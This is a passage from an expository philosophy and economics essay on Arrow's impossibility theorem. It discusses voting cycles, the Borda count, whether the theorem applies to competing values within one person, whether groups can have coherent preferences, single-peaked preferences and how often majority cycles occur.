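- B to C, because only X prefers C to B, and X cannot win alone;
- C to A, because only Y prefers A to C, and Y cannot win alone.

If the winning group has only one member and she is not a dictator, some group without her must also be able to win. D'Antoni uses these two groups to construct a different profile that produces a cycle in the collective preferences.

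Profiles less symmetrical than Condorcet's can also produce cycles. For seven voters under majority rule, D'Antoni's procedure finds one in which three voters rank the options BCA, two ACB, one CAB and one ABC. The group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by four votes to three.

In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) extend this approach to rankings with ties. They also prove that for any rule that meets all the conditions except social ordering, some profile produces a cycle through every option. If a cycle included only three of ten options, the group might still prefer a fourth to all the others, but a cycle through all ten leaves the group with no first, second or last choice.

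Bonifacio's proof instead derives a contradiction with the Pareto condition. He calls a profile dictatorial if the group's ranking matches some member's and no member with a different ranking could change the group's ranking by changing only their own. He shows that if every profile is dictatorial, the same member is the dictator in all of them. If some profile is not dictatorial, he uses independence to rearrange the members' rankings, without altering the group's, until every member prefers the group's last choice to its first, which violates the Pareto condition.

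### Which conditions familiar rules break

Each of the following rules breaks one of the five conditions and meets the other four, at least when there are three or more voters. So if we drop any one condition, some rule meets the rest.

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Majority voting on each pair of options | Social ordering |
| The Borda count | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
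| Copy one member's ranking | Non-dictatorship |
| Use a fixed ranking, whatever the members want | Pareto |
| Majority voting, with no result if it fails to give a ranking | Unrestricted domain |

The Borda count is named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, although the medieval writer Ramon Llull had proposed it centuries earlier. Each voter gives the options points according to her ranking. With four options, her first choice gets four points, her second three, her third two and her last one. The group then ranks the options by their total points. Totals can't form a cycle, so the result is always a proper ranking. Condorcet's three voters would give each of their three options six points in total, so the group would rank all three equal.

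To see how the Borda count breaks independence, suppose three voters rank four candidates as follows.

| Voter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, C, D, B |
| 2 | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D |
| 3 | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D |
| Points for A | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 |
| Points for B | 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |

Before the change, B beats A by 11 points to 10. Voter 1 then moves B from second place to last. She still prefers A to B, and the other two prefer B to A as before, so no one has changed her mind about which is better. But B falls to 9 points, and A now wins.

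The example also shows how a voter can cheat. If voter 1's true ranking is A, B, C, D, she can get her favourite elected by pretending to like B least. Borda reportedly answered this complaint by saying that his scheme was meant for honest people. But the scheme would violate independence even if voter 1 had sincerely changed her mind and ranked B last.

Arrow's own example against the Borda count is slightly different. Two voters rank four candidates W, X, Y, Z, and a third ranks them Y, Z, W, X. With the same points as before, W beats Y by 10 to 8. If X withdraws and the points become three, two and one, W and Y tie with 7 each. The tie is odd because all three voters ranked X below W. But Arrow's example removes a candidate without changing the voters' opinions, whereas the independence condition changes their opinions and keeps the same candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy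 describes a long dispute about whether Arrow confused two conditions.

Two people might try a simpler rule, under which the group shares any preference they agree on and is indifferent where they disagree. This treats them equally, but it fails for a profile in Arrow's 1950 proof, where one person ranks the options ABC and the other CAB. Both prefer A to B, so the group does too. They disagree about A and C and about B and C, so the group is indifferent between the options in each pair. But if A is as good as C and C is as good as B, A can't be better than B, so the rule violates social ordering even though it produces no cycle of strict preferences.

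### One profile or many

The Borda count gives a coherent ranking both before and after voter 1 changes her mind. It breaks the independence condition because of how the rankings for these two profiles are related, so a group that only ever had one profile could not break the condition.

The theorem therefore does not imply that a particular group, with the preferences its members actually have, lacks a coherent ranking. Even Condorcet's three voters could, as a group, rank their options equal or rank them A, B, C without overriding any unanimous preference, since they don't all agree on any pair. They can't have a rule that meets Arrow's conditions across all 2,197 profiles, but whether they need one is a separate question.

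Non-dictatorship also means much less when there is only one profile. Suppose three people decide between each pair of options by majority vote, and two rank the options ABC while the third ranks them CBA. The group's ranking is ABC, which matches the first voter's on every pair. Looking at this profile alone, we would have to count her as a dictator, even though, as the theorist Aanund Hylland observed, there is nothing undemocratic about one person happening to be on the winning side every time.

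## Does Arrow's theorem apply to the competing values inside one person?

The proof of Arrow's theorem needs only a list of rankings and a rule that turns every such list into one overall ranking, so the voters don't have to be people. Someone who cares about several things also has a list of rankings, one for each thing. If the theorem shows that a group can't have coherent preferences, it seems to show the same about her.

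The woman with three job offers is in exactly this position. Her scores rank the jobs as follows.

| Value | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A | B | C |
| Interest | B | C | A |
| Friendship | C | A | B |

This is Condorcet's profile with values in place of voters. Job A is better than B on pay and friendship, B is better than C on pay and interest, and C is better than A on interest and friendship. If she prefers whichever job is better on more of her values, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

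### Counting values like votes

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that we should expect cycles when preferences depend on many criteria. As Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, his evidence included an informal experiment in which he asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners.

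| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Seventeen students chose A over B, B over C and C over A, as they would if they counted the qualities on which each partner was better. Nobody produced the opposite cycle.

The shared direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student who ranked the partners by intelligence and slipped once, on A against C, would produce the same cycle, and 21 students did rank them by intelligence. But slips can hardly explain all seventeen cases, since nearly half of those who went by intelligence would have had to slip on the same question, so some students probably did count qualities. Because the other 45 ranked the partners consistently, the experiment gives little support to May's larger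 conclusion that in many economic situations no utility function describes people's preferences even approximately.

The economist Gordon Tullock objected in 1964 that such cycles cannot be real preferences. If a student with this cycle picks one partner from all three, his pick will contradict one of his earlier choices. If he picks A, for example, he seems to like A better than C. Tullock's argument assumes that someone who picks A from three options would also prefer A to C if those were the only two, which someone with cyclic preferences would deny. A committee with a majority cycle can also pick an option, by drawing lots if necessary, even though most of its members will still prefer some other option. Asking people to choose from all the options is still useful, because they then consider them together. Some of the Warwick students' cycles disappeared when Butler and Pogrebna had them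 rank three lotteries at once.

A more recent test of romantic choice found few cycles. *Transitive mate preferences* (Wang, He and He, 2021) had participants choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, for both short-term and long-term relationships. Four models that assume transitive preferences all fit the choices better overall than four that allow cycles. The best-fitting model was the strictest one, which assumes that if someone usually chooses A over B and B over C, they choose A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices.

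Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that cycles are hard to produce because people can weigh an advantage on one criterion against a drawback on another, and are more inclined to do so once they notice a cycle in their choices. Counting the criteria that favor each option can produce a cycle, even when one option is better than another on eleven of twelve equally important criteria and so seems obviously better. Suppose the first criterion ranks twelve options from 1 to 12, the second from 2 to 12 and then 1, and so on. Each option is then better than the next on eleven criteria, and option 12 is better than option 1 on eleven.

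The result of counting also depends on how we divide up the criteria. In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi thinks that cycles can be reasonable when several criteria matter about equally. But one of his examples shows a weakness in counting. A voter compares two candidates, X and Y, on five criteria in each of three policy areas. The table shows which candidate is better in each case.

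| Criterion | Foreign policy | Social policy | Education policy | Better in more areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant education | X | X | Y | X |
| Experience | X | Y | X | X |
| Negotiating skill | Y | X | X | X |
| Expertise | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Political contacts | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Better on more criteria | Y | Y | Y | |

Candidate Y is better in every policy area, but X is better on three of the five criteria. Nurmi concludes that the voter may have no preference between them. I think the example mainly shows that she shouldn't decide by counting criteria. A group is already made up of separate people, but there is no equally natural way to divide one person's values. If the woman choosing a job splits pay into salary and pension, and job A is better than C on both, then A and C tie at two values each. Her cycle of strict preferences disappears, even though the jobs are the same.

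The best-known argument for majority rule also doesn't apply to the competing values inside one person. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions when a profile contains only rankings. One of them, anonymity, requires that swapping two voters' preferences never changes the result. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, point out that we require anonymity to be fair to voters. But nobody owes fairness to values such as pay and friendship, and one may matter more than the other.

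### The problem of finding any rule

Arrow's theorem still applies to a person who stops counting her values as equal votes, because it also covers rules that treat values unequally. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1991 that individual choice is as problematic as collective choice. If a person has to form her preferences by combining conflicting values, her task resembles a committee's. We tend to think of individual choice as easier because we assume each person already has preferences, which her choices reveal. But the fact that she can choose something proves little, since committees reach decisions too.

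D'Ambrosio and Hedden study the same problem in words such as "healthy" and "good", whose application depends on several dimensions. Each of Arrow's conditions has a counterpart for dimensions. The Pareto condition, for example, becomes the claim that an option better on every dimension is better overall. If all the conditions held, we could say that one person was healthier than another in some respect, but never that she was healthier overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible because people use such words without trouble, and they conclude that at least one condition must usually fail.

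One of a person's values is a dictator if the person always prefers the option it favours. Honesty is a dictator for a man who considers pay only when two options are equally honest. Letting one value dictate is unfair to nobody, so some people can escape the theorem by dropping its condition against dictators. The woman choosing a job can't, because she would give up some of each value for enough of the others.

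She could also accept gaps in her ranking, and prefer one job to another only if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. But each of her three jobs is best on one value, so she could not rank any of them against the others. D'Ambrosio and Hedden leave open whether such comparisons can have gaps, but doubt that the gaps are this widespread. The two remaining replies are more promising. One concerns the range of profiles a rule must handle, and the other concerns the information it may use.

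### Can a value rank the same options differently?

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that unrestricted domain, the demand that a rule work for every profile, makes no sense for values. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, quote her claim that "a given evaluative criterion cannot 'change its mind' about given alternatives". Voter 1 may come to prefer B to A, but if job A pays more than job B, A must rank higher for pay. Reversing that ranking would require changing the salaries, which would make them different offers. On this view there is only one profile, so the person's overall ranking can't violate independence.

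Hedden and Nebel reply that the woman may not know which job has the friendlier colleagues, and may want a way of deciding that works whatever she finds out. Some options can also change without becoming different options, as when a government policy does less for equality than expected.

Their main reply is that a similar impossibility can arise with only one profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the first such theorems to Robert Parks and, independently, to Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, in 1976. These theorems replace independence with neutrality, which requires the rule to treat two pairs of options alike if the individual rankings follow the same pattern in both. Suppose job A is better than job B for pay and friendship but less interesting, and job D compares with job E in the same way. If the woman prefers A to B, neutrality requires her to prefer D to E.

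She has a good reason to refuse if A is only slightly duller than B but D would be extremely boring. This version of neutrality is plausible only for someone who knows which job is more interesting but not how much more.

Hedden and Nebel defend a version that does take account of amounts, in which the levels of two options on every value determine how they compare overall. Hurley rejected this too. She imagined a theory that maximises total welfare unless someone would fall below a minimum level of resources, in which case equality matters more. Whether anyone falls below the minimum seems to change the weights of welfare and equality without being a value itself. Hedden and Nebel answer that the number of people below the minimum may be a further value that she left out. They suspect that most apparent changes in weight can be explained this way, but admit they have not shown this for every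 case.

### Using amounts as well as rankings

Rankings omit much of what the woman knows. She gives job A a 2 for interest and job B a 9, but a ranking records only that B is more interesting. Arrow's doubts about adding up different people's utilities don't apply here, because she can ask herself how much pay she would give up for more interesting work.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden cite a result by the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that a rule can meet the rest of Arrow's conditions if it may compare the sizes of differences across dimensions. One such rule is to add up weighted scores, which can't produce a cycle. A job that is better on every value gets a higher total, and no single value always prevails. Independence also holds if we apply it to scores instead of rankings, because each job's total depends only on its own scores. Changing job C can't reverse the order of A and B, though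 it could in a Borda count.

Some rules don't need a rate of exchange between points on different scales. If every scale has a true zero and no negative levels, as length and mass do, a person can multiply each option's levels together. If we treat the job scores as such amounts, the products for A, B and C are 108, 162 and 35. Changing the unit for pay would multiply all three products by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged. She can make a value matter more by raising its level to a higher power before multiplying.

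With so much information available, too many rules meet Arrow's conditions. Depending on the weights, the three jobs can come out in any order, and the conditions don't determine which weights are right. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think this often makes "better overall" vague. If the woman's values permit several sets of weights, a job that comes out ahead on all of them is definitely better. When the order changes from one permitted set to another, there may be no definite fact about which job is better, as Broome holds about law and the clarinet.

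### Values on different scales

Different values may allow different kinds of measurement. Hedden and Nebel give the example of a life that contains pleasure, satisfied preferences and the contemplation of beauty. Perhaps one life can contain twice as much pleasure as another. Preference satisfaction might be more like temperature in Celsius, where differences are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary, and beauty might allow only a ranking.

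Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that when values are on separate scales of this sort, any rule for combining them that meets conditions much like Arrow's uses only one group of values that share a scale. It ignores the others, even when breaking ties. To meet the conditions, the rule must produce a complete and transitive ranking for every combination of levels, using only those levels. It must respect the Pareto condition and not depend on arbitrary choices of unit or zero. It must also be continuous, which means that if one option is better than another, sufficiently small changes to either don't reverse this.

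An example with two values shows how this happens. Suppose one life has more satisfaction, another has more beauty, and the first is better overall. The unit for satisfaction is arbitrary, so we can write the first life's advantage as a tiny number. The numbers for beauty mean only "more" or "less", so we can write the second life's advantage as a huge one. Those numbers could also describe a different pair of lives, with a tiny difference in satisfaction and a huge difference in beauty. A rule that uses only the numbers must rank both pairs the same way, so the life with more satisfaction ranks higher whenever the two values conflict. Beauty has no effect on the ranking even when two lives are equally satisfying. If it broke the tie, adding the slightest satisfaction to the less beautiful life would reverse their order, which continuity forbids.

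One response is to discard the extra information and treat every value as a ranking, but then Arrow's theorem applies again. Another is to score each option's beauty by how many others it surpasses, as the Borda count does, but then the scores depend on which options are on the list. Dropping continuity permits lexical priorities, which suit some values but not most.

Hedden and Nebel instead argue that a ranking of lives may well depend on changes in the lives themselves, even though it should not depend on the units used to measure them. If all the numbers in a list of lengths double, someone may have switched from inches to half-inches, or every object may be twice as long. They therefore propose to state rules in terms of quantities, such as 5 kilograms, instead of numbers, such as 5. A rule can then treat a particular gain in satisfaction as worth a particular loss of beauty without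 treating every other gain and loss in the same way.

This reply seems correct to me, and Hedden and Nebel note that it also works against Arrow's theorem. It shows that a sensible rule is possible, but not which rule a person should use. Hedden and Nebel doubt that one method suits every concept.

### Does improving one value improve the whole?

All these replies keep the Pareto condition, though philosophers have disputed whether it holds for values. Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, defend a strong version, on which one option is better overall than another if it is better on at least one value and at least as good on all the others.

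Ruth Chang objects that adding pleasure to a life could make it worse by unbalancing it. Hedden and Muñoz imagine a life that scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another that scores 100 and 50. If imbalance makes the second life worse, they say, balance must be a value too. They measure it as minus twice the gap between the other two scores, which gives 0 for the first life and −100 for the second. The second life is then worse in one respect, so the principle doesn't imply that it is better overall.

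Hedden and Muñoz treat having too much of a good thing similarly. A latte can contain too much milk, but it can't be too close to the ideal ratio of milk to coffee, which is what makes it good. The philosopher Cristian Constantinescu also raises the objection that two mildly insightful extra lines might make a novel more insightful without making it better. Hedden and Muñoz reply that any change large enough to make the novel more insightful also makes it better, however slightly.

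A critic may suspect that Hedden and Nebel can rescue the Pareto condition from any counterexample by adding another value to the list. They do build part of the condition into their definition, since they count something as a dimension of value only if overall value responds to it. Adding values also weakens the case for unrestricted domain, the requirement that a rule handle every combination of levels. If balance is added to pleasure and meaning, for example, those two determine it, so no life can score 100, 50 and 0 on the three. Hedden and Nebel acknowledge that a rule doesn't need to handle combinations that can't occur, but they add that an impossibility result can survive some restrictions on the profiles.

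The principle must not be any stronger. If an option counted as better overall whenever it was better on one value and not worse on any other, we would get cycles when a value left some options unranked. Hedden and Muñoz show this with an argument from the philosopher Caspar Hare, which we can apply to law and the clarinet. Suppose a mother cares about the careers of her three children and can choose among three plans.

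| Plan | First child | Second child | Third child |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clarinet | Law, $90,000 | Law, $80,000 |
| B | Law, $80,000 | Clarinet | Law, $90,000 |
| C | Law, $90,000 | Law, $80,000 | Clarinet |

If neither law job is better or worse than the clarinet, plan B is better than A for the third child and not worse for the others. By the same reasoning, C is better than B because of the first child, and A is better than C because of the second. The version that Hedden and Muñoz defend avoids this cycle by not ranking the plans, since B is not at least as good as A for the first two children.

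### How far values resemble voters

The comparison between values and voters is closest when a person has only rankings to go on. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe someone who knows nothing about computers and consults several magazines that each rank the same models. She is buying the computer for herself, but she can't tell how much better one model is than another. Arrow's theorem applies to any general method she might use to combine the rankings, and following the majority could leave her preferring model A to B, B to C, and C to A.

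People usually know more about their own values than this. The woman choosing a job knows roughly how dull job A would be, and she can imagine taking it and compare it as a whole with job B. She doesn't need a formula that would also work for every other set of jobs. If she is unsure how much pay she would give up for more interesting work, her ranking may be incomplete or vague, but this would not produce a cycle.

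Values may be harder to combine than voters' preferences in one respect. Hedden and Nebel point out that two people's welfare is at least the same kind of thing, whereas it seems to make no sense to ask whether someone has more knowledge than pleasure. But a person can decide how much pleasure she would give up to learn something without measuring both in a common unit, and her willingness to make that exchange is itself one of her preferences. A committee deciding how much one member should lose so that another can gain may get a different answer from each member, and it then faces its original problem of combining different preferences.

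## Does the theorem show that groups cannot have coherent preferences?

The political scientist William Riker thought so. In 1982 he used Arrow's theorem to attack what he called populism, the view that laws and policies in a democracy ought to express the will of the people. According to *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* (Ingham, 2018), Riker held that the theorem undermined the logical foundations of this view. If no acceptable method can combine citizens' rankings into a ranking for the people, then there is no popular will for elections to express.

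The economist Alex Tabarrok makes a broader claim in *Popularizing Arrow's Theorem II* (2010), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. If we watch a rational person choose for long enough, we learn what she wants. When a group chooses, he writes, "there are no underlying preferences to uncover". He illustrates this with a customer called Andy, who behaves as groups can. Andy orders chocolate ice cream, hears that the shop has run out of strawberry, and switches to vanilla. Another time he orders chocolate, learns that it comes with free sprinkles, which he likes, and again switches to vanilla. He also prefers apples to bananas, bananas to coconuts, and coconuts to apples. Tabarrok reads Arrow's theorem as showing that no method of group choice can rule out all three kinds of behaviour.

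A group whose members have settled preferences can avoid all three. Suppose they rank the flavours, add up Borda points once, and from then on pick whichever flavour in stock has the most points. Running out of strawberry can't change the order of chocolate and vanilla, because nobody recalculates the points. If sprinkles move chocolate up in some members' rankings, chocolate gains points and no other flavour does. The group's preferences can't form a cycle, because they follow the point totals. The Borda count does violate independence, but only because the group might have ranked chocolate and vanilla differently if its members had felt differently about strawberry, and that wouldn't show in the group's actual choices.

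Arrow's theorem is about rules that cover every possible profile, while Tabarrok's conclusion is about groups, and each group has only one profile at a time. The theorem supports his conclusion only if a group's preferences must meet all of Arrow's conditions, and critics have challenged several of those conditions.

### Does a group need an ordering?

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 to the condition of social ordering, which requires the group's preferences to be complete and transitive. Isaac Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, quotes his argument at length. If only individuals have ends and values, Buchanan thought, we can't ask whether a group is rational. If a group is a separate being with values of its own, we should judge its choices by those values and not by its members' rankings. Either way, he concluded, Arrow was wrong to demand a rational group preference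 that depends on individuals' preferences.

Buchanan chose the first option. He and Gordon Tullock developed it in *The Calculus of Consent*, where the chapter *Individual Rationality in Social Choice* starts from the presumption that only individuals choose. They see no reason to expect the results of a voting rule to show any order, or to think such order desirable. Buchanan therefore agrees with Tabarrok that groups have no preferences, but his reason does not depend on the theorem, and he would say the same of a committee whose majority votes never formed a cycle.

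Levi replies that economists already treat families and firms as agents with goals. A group's choice may be nothing more than its members' choices, but it can still be a choice, just as a person's choice is still a choice even if it is nothing more than events in her brain. Levi also sees no contradiction in a group preference that depends on individual preferences, since both people and institutions can aim to promote other people's interests. This answers the charge of inconsistency, though Levi does not claim that every group is an agent.

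In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow defended transitivity without claiming that groups have minds. He argued that a group's final choice should not depend on the path it takes to get there. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Charles Plott made this idea precise in 1973. Suppose a committee divides its options into smaller sets, chooses from each set, and then chooses among the winners. Its choice is path independent if every way of dividing the options leads to the same result.

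Condorcet's voters fail this test under majority rule, since majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the first votes are A against B and B against C, the winners are A and B, and A wins the final vote. If the first votes are A against C and B against C, the winners are C and B, and B wins the final vote.

But path independence doesn't require full transitivity. Plott showed that it is enough for strict preferences to be transitive, even if indifference is not, as with the coffee drinker who can't taste a single extra lump of sugar. Amartya Sen had already shown that a group can meet this weaker requirement and all of Arrow's other conditions if it is indifferent wherever its members disagree. He did not expect people to find this rule attractive. In a country of millions, a single person who likes things as they are could stop the group from preferring any reform.

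Allan Gibbard proved that every rule of this type creates an oligarchy. The group prefers A to B whenever all the oligarchs do, but never when one of them prefers B to A. A single oligarch is a dictator. If there are several oligarchs but not everyone is one, some members have a veto and others don't. Treating all members equally requires giving each of them a veto.

A group could require even less, only that its strict preferences never form a cycle. There would then always be an option to which it preferred no other. Requiring more than a bare majority can prevent cycles, but the majority has to be very large. Suppose four voters rank four options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Three of the four prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A, so even a three-quarters rule produces a cycle.

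A higher threshold would prevent such a cycle. Each voter's ranking is transitive, so she can agree with at most three of the four steps, and the steps can't all have the support of more than three quarters of the voters. With *k* options, a cycle is impossible only if the required share is greater than (*k* − 1)/*k*. With ten options, more than nine tenths of the members would have to agree before the group preferred any option to another.

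Levi suggests a different way to relax the condition. He doubts that a rational agent, whether a person or a group, must settle every conflict among its values before it chooses. If the woman who can't rank law against the clarinet is rational, a group with gaps in its preferences where its members disagree may be rational too. Such a group resembles a person whose preferences require several utility functions, and the group has one for each member. Its preferences are transitive, but when its members disagree about every pair of options, as Condorcet's voters do, it has no preferences.

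### Nader, Solomon and the options in between

Independence has attracted more criticism than any other condition. Arrow argued in 1963 that a group could ideally observe its members' preferences among the available options, but had no way to observe their preferences among options it could not choose. Gerry Mackie replied in 2003 with the example of the 2000 US presidential election. Whether the voters as a group preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush should not depend on what they thought of Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't running. But Ralph Nader was running, and independence also forbids using their opinions of him, which were as easy to observe as their opinions of Gore.

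Opinions about a third option can matter a great deal when choosing between two others. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, illustrates this with the biblical story of King Solomon, an example he credits to Piotr Dworczak. Two women claim the same baby, and Solomon can give it to the first, give it to the second, or have it cut in half. Suppose the first woman would rather lose the baby to her rival than see it die, and the second would rather see it die. Solomon gives the baby to the first. If their attitudes to the baby's death were reversed, he would give it to the second. In both cases each woman most wants the baby for herself, so their preferences between the first two options are the same, and independence would require the same verdict.

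Pearce also gives a general argument against independence. He imagines a sympathetic observer who has to rank the options for a group. She is unsure what each option would be like for each member, but she has beliefs about it and satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. When she learns the members' rankings, she revises her beliefs and ranks the options by their expected value. Her ranking is complete and transitive whatever the members' rankings are. She respects unanimous preferences, and since she knows nothing to distinguish one member from another, nobody is a dictator. By Arrow's theorem, she must violate independence. Pearce concludes that a rational observer would want the information that independence requires her to ignore.

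This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the theorem rules out a coherent ranking that takes everyone into account. It is less clear that the observer's ranking is the group's own, because another equally rational observer with different beliefs about how people feel could rank the same options differently for the same people.

The economist Eric Maskin has proposed a way to weaken independence without an observer. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) describes his condition, which lets the group's ranking of A and B depend on which of the two each member prefers and how many options she places between them. The Borda count meets this condition. A voter who ranks A immediately above B gives A one more point than B, and if she puts two options between them, three more. The difference between the two totals therefore depends only on the information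 Maskin allows. Maskin proved in 2025 that the Borda count is the only rule that meets his condition along with some others, so weakening independence in this way leaves one rule instead of none.

Maskin's idea is that the number of options a voter ranks between A and B indicates how strongly the voter prefers A to B. Sen had pointed out that this is weak evidence, because many options can lie close together in value and two neighbouring options can be far apart. Suppose some members of a group rank chocolate first, strawberry second and vanilla last, while the rest rank vanilla first, chocolate second and strawberry last. If the shop lists five nearly identical kinds of strawberry instead of one, chocolate's Borda score rises relative to vanilla's, although nobody's tastes have changed. A Borda ranking is coherent, but it depends on which options are listed.

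### Samuelson's single profile

The economist Paul Samuelson thought a society did not need a rule that covers every profile. He and Abram Bergson had worked with what they called a social welfare function, which ranks the possible states of a society according to some ethical view. Three people could rank three options in 2,197 ways, but Samuelson wrote in 1967 that "one and only one" of these patterns was needed. Ian Little had similarly argued in 1952 that if people's tastes change, we may want a new ranking, but we don't require it to differ from the old one in any particular way. Independence is such a requirement, so on this view Arrow's theorem does not apply.

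Parks, and Kemp and Ng, aimed their single-profile theorems at Samuelson. Those theorems rely on neutrality, which requires treating pairs of options alike when they show the same pattern of preferences. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, set out a version that also assumes a very varied profile, in which every possible pattern of preferences over three options occurs somewhere among the options the group actually has. With three members there are 380 such patterns, not counting those that differ only in the options' names, and 14 options contain only 364 sets of three. The group would therefore need at least 15 options, so this theorem doesn't apply to Condorcet's voters.

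Samuelson objected to neutrality itself, with an example about dividing 100 chocolates between two people. Suppose each wants as many as possible, and the first person has all 100. If we think it would be better to move one chocolate to the second person, neutrality requires us to approve every further transfer until the second person has all 100, because the first person opposes each transfer and the second favors it. Pearce suggests that neutrality might be more reasonable for choices that are not obviously about who gets what, such as a choice among public goods.

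Arrow and Sen had a better reply to Samuelson. He allowed that the single profile "could be any one", so he was committed to a ranking for every profile. He was really rejecting any required connection between the rankings for different profiles. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree that this was the real issue, and criticise Samuelson for praising independence, which is a connection of this kind. They still conclude that the theorem does not undermine his social welfare functions. Arrow had insisted from the start that it was fatal to them, though Herrade Igersheim notes in the history *The Death of Welfare Economics* that he seemed to soften his position in the early 1980s.

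Fleurbaey and Mongin point to a criterion devised by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler, which comes close to a function Samuelson sketched. In a simple version, suppose Ann has 10 apples and 2 oranges, and Bob has 3 apples and 11 oranges. We ask each of them what equal number of apples and oranges would be exactly as good as what they have. Ann says 5 of each and Bob says 8. We then rank every way of dividing the fruit by the lower of the two answers. If moving an apple and an orange from Bob to Ann changes the answers to 6 and 7, the lower one rises from 5 to 6, so the group prefers the transfer.

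These scores give a complete and transitive ranking. If a change makes both people better off, both answers rise, so the rule meets the Pareto condition. Neither person is a dictator, and nobody has to judge whether Ann is happier than Bob. But the rule breaks independence. If Ann had liked apples more, she might have said her original basket was as good as 8 of each. The transfer would then change the answers from 8 and 8 to 9 and 7, and the group would oppose it, even though Ann would still want it and Bob would still object.

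The rule is also somewhat arbitrary. Asking about baskets with twice as many apples as oranges might have produced a different ranking. Pearce recalls that before 1950 economists thought this was the main difficulty, because reasonable people could disagree about which social ranking to use and economics alone could not settle it. After Arrow, most came to think no acceptable ranking existed. For a group with a single profile, the older view was closer to the truth. Ann and Bob have many coherent rankings to choose from, and the theorem gives them no reason to prefer one.

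### Three bears and a pot of porridge

A group can also keep independence and majority rule if its members' preferences are similar enough in structure. Duncan Black showed this in 1948, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his result with three bears sharing a pot of porridge.

| Bear | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papa | Hot | Warm | Cold |
| Mama | Cold | Warm | Hot |
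| Baby | Warm | Hot | Cold |

Mama and Baby prefer warm porridge to hot, and Papa and Baby prefer both warm and hot to cold. The majority preferences therefore have no cycle and rank warm first, hot second and cold third.

The bears disagree about what is best, but their preferences are single-peaked. This means we can arrange the options along a line, here by temperature, so that each bear has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it on either side. Black proved that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line, majority voting always gives a ranking. Its top option is the favourite of the median voter, here Baby, whose favourite is in the middle when the voters' favourites are put in order along the line.

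The proof that there is no cycle is short if we leave out ties. Take any three options on the line, and call them left, middle and right. With single-peaked preferences, nobody ranks middle last. Suppose a majority prefers left to middle. Everyone in that majority must rank right last, so they also prefer left to right. This means majorities can't prefer left to middle, middle to right, and right to left. The same argument rules out a cycle in the other direction.

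Changing one bear's ranking is enough to produce a cycle. Suppose Papa still likes hot porridge best but now prefers cold to warm. Majorities then prefer hot to cold, cold to warm, and warm to hot. Papa's new ranking is not single-peaked, since he puts the middle temperature last.

With an even number of voters, ties can make the group's preferences intransitive even when every voter's preferences are single-peaked. If one voter ranks three options CAB and another ranks them BCA, both rankings are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. The voters tie on A against B and on B against C, but both prefer C to A. The group can solve this by adding an imaginary voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, much as a committee gives its chair a casting vote.

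Real electorates don't fit Black's condition perfectly. Ingham cites a study by Michel Regenwetter and others that found no electorate in which everyone's preferences were single-peaked. For some questions, the condition cannot hold. Suppose three selfish people use majority rule to divide $100. In any division, at least one person gets some money, and the other two would both gain by taking that person's share and splitting it. So for every division, there is another that a majority prefers.

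### How often majorities form cycles

Suppose each voter is independently and equally likely to have any of the six strict rankings of three options. Three voters can then have 216 combinations of rankings. A majority cycle occurs only if their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, or the reverse rankings CBA, ACB and BAC. Each set can be divided among the voters in six ways, so the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or about 5.6%. For very large groups it is about 8.8%. With five options and a very large group, the chance that no option beats all the others is about 25%.

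These figures assume that voters' opinions have nothing in common. In a large electorate, even a slight shared leaning usually prevents a cycle. Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman took ballots from elections run by the Electoral Reform Society in Britain and looked at three candidates at a time. They found majority cycles in under 1% of cases, and the same was true of American survey data. In a 2014 review of published studies, Adrian Van Deemen found a higher rate, with 25 cycles in 265 elections, or about 9%. But researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle than one without, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to large elections. Riker gave historical examples of cycles in politics, which Mackie disputes in his book.

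Discussion may make cycles rarer still. David Miller suggested in 1992 that discussion could make preferences single-peaked by leading people to agree on what a question is about, even if they still disagree about the answer. Christian List and three colleagues tested this in 2013 with data from Deliberative Polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss an issue and answer the same questions before and after. Preferences moved closer to being single-peaked, especially on issues that had received little public attention, although participants did not generally agree more about which option was best. This supports Miller's idea, but the evidence comes from organised discussions among volunteers, not from election campaigns.

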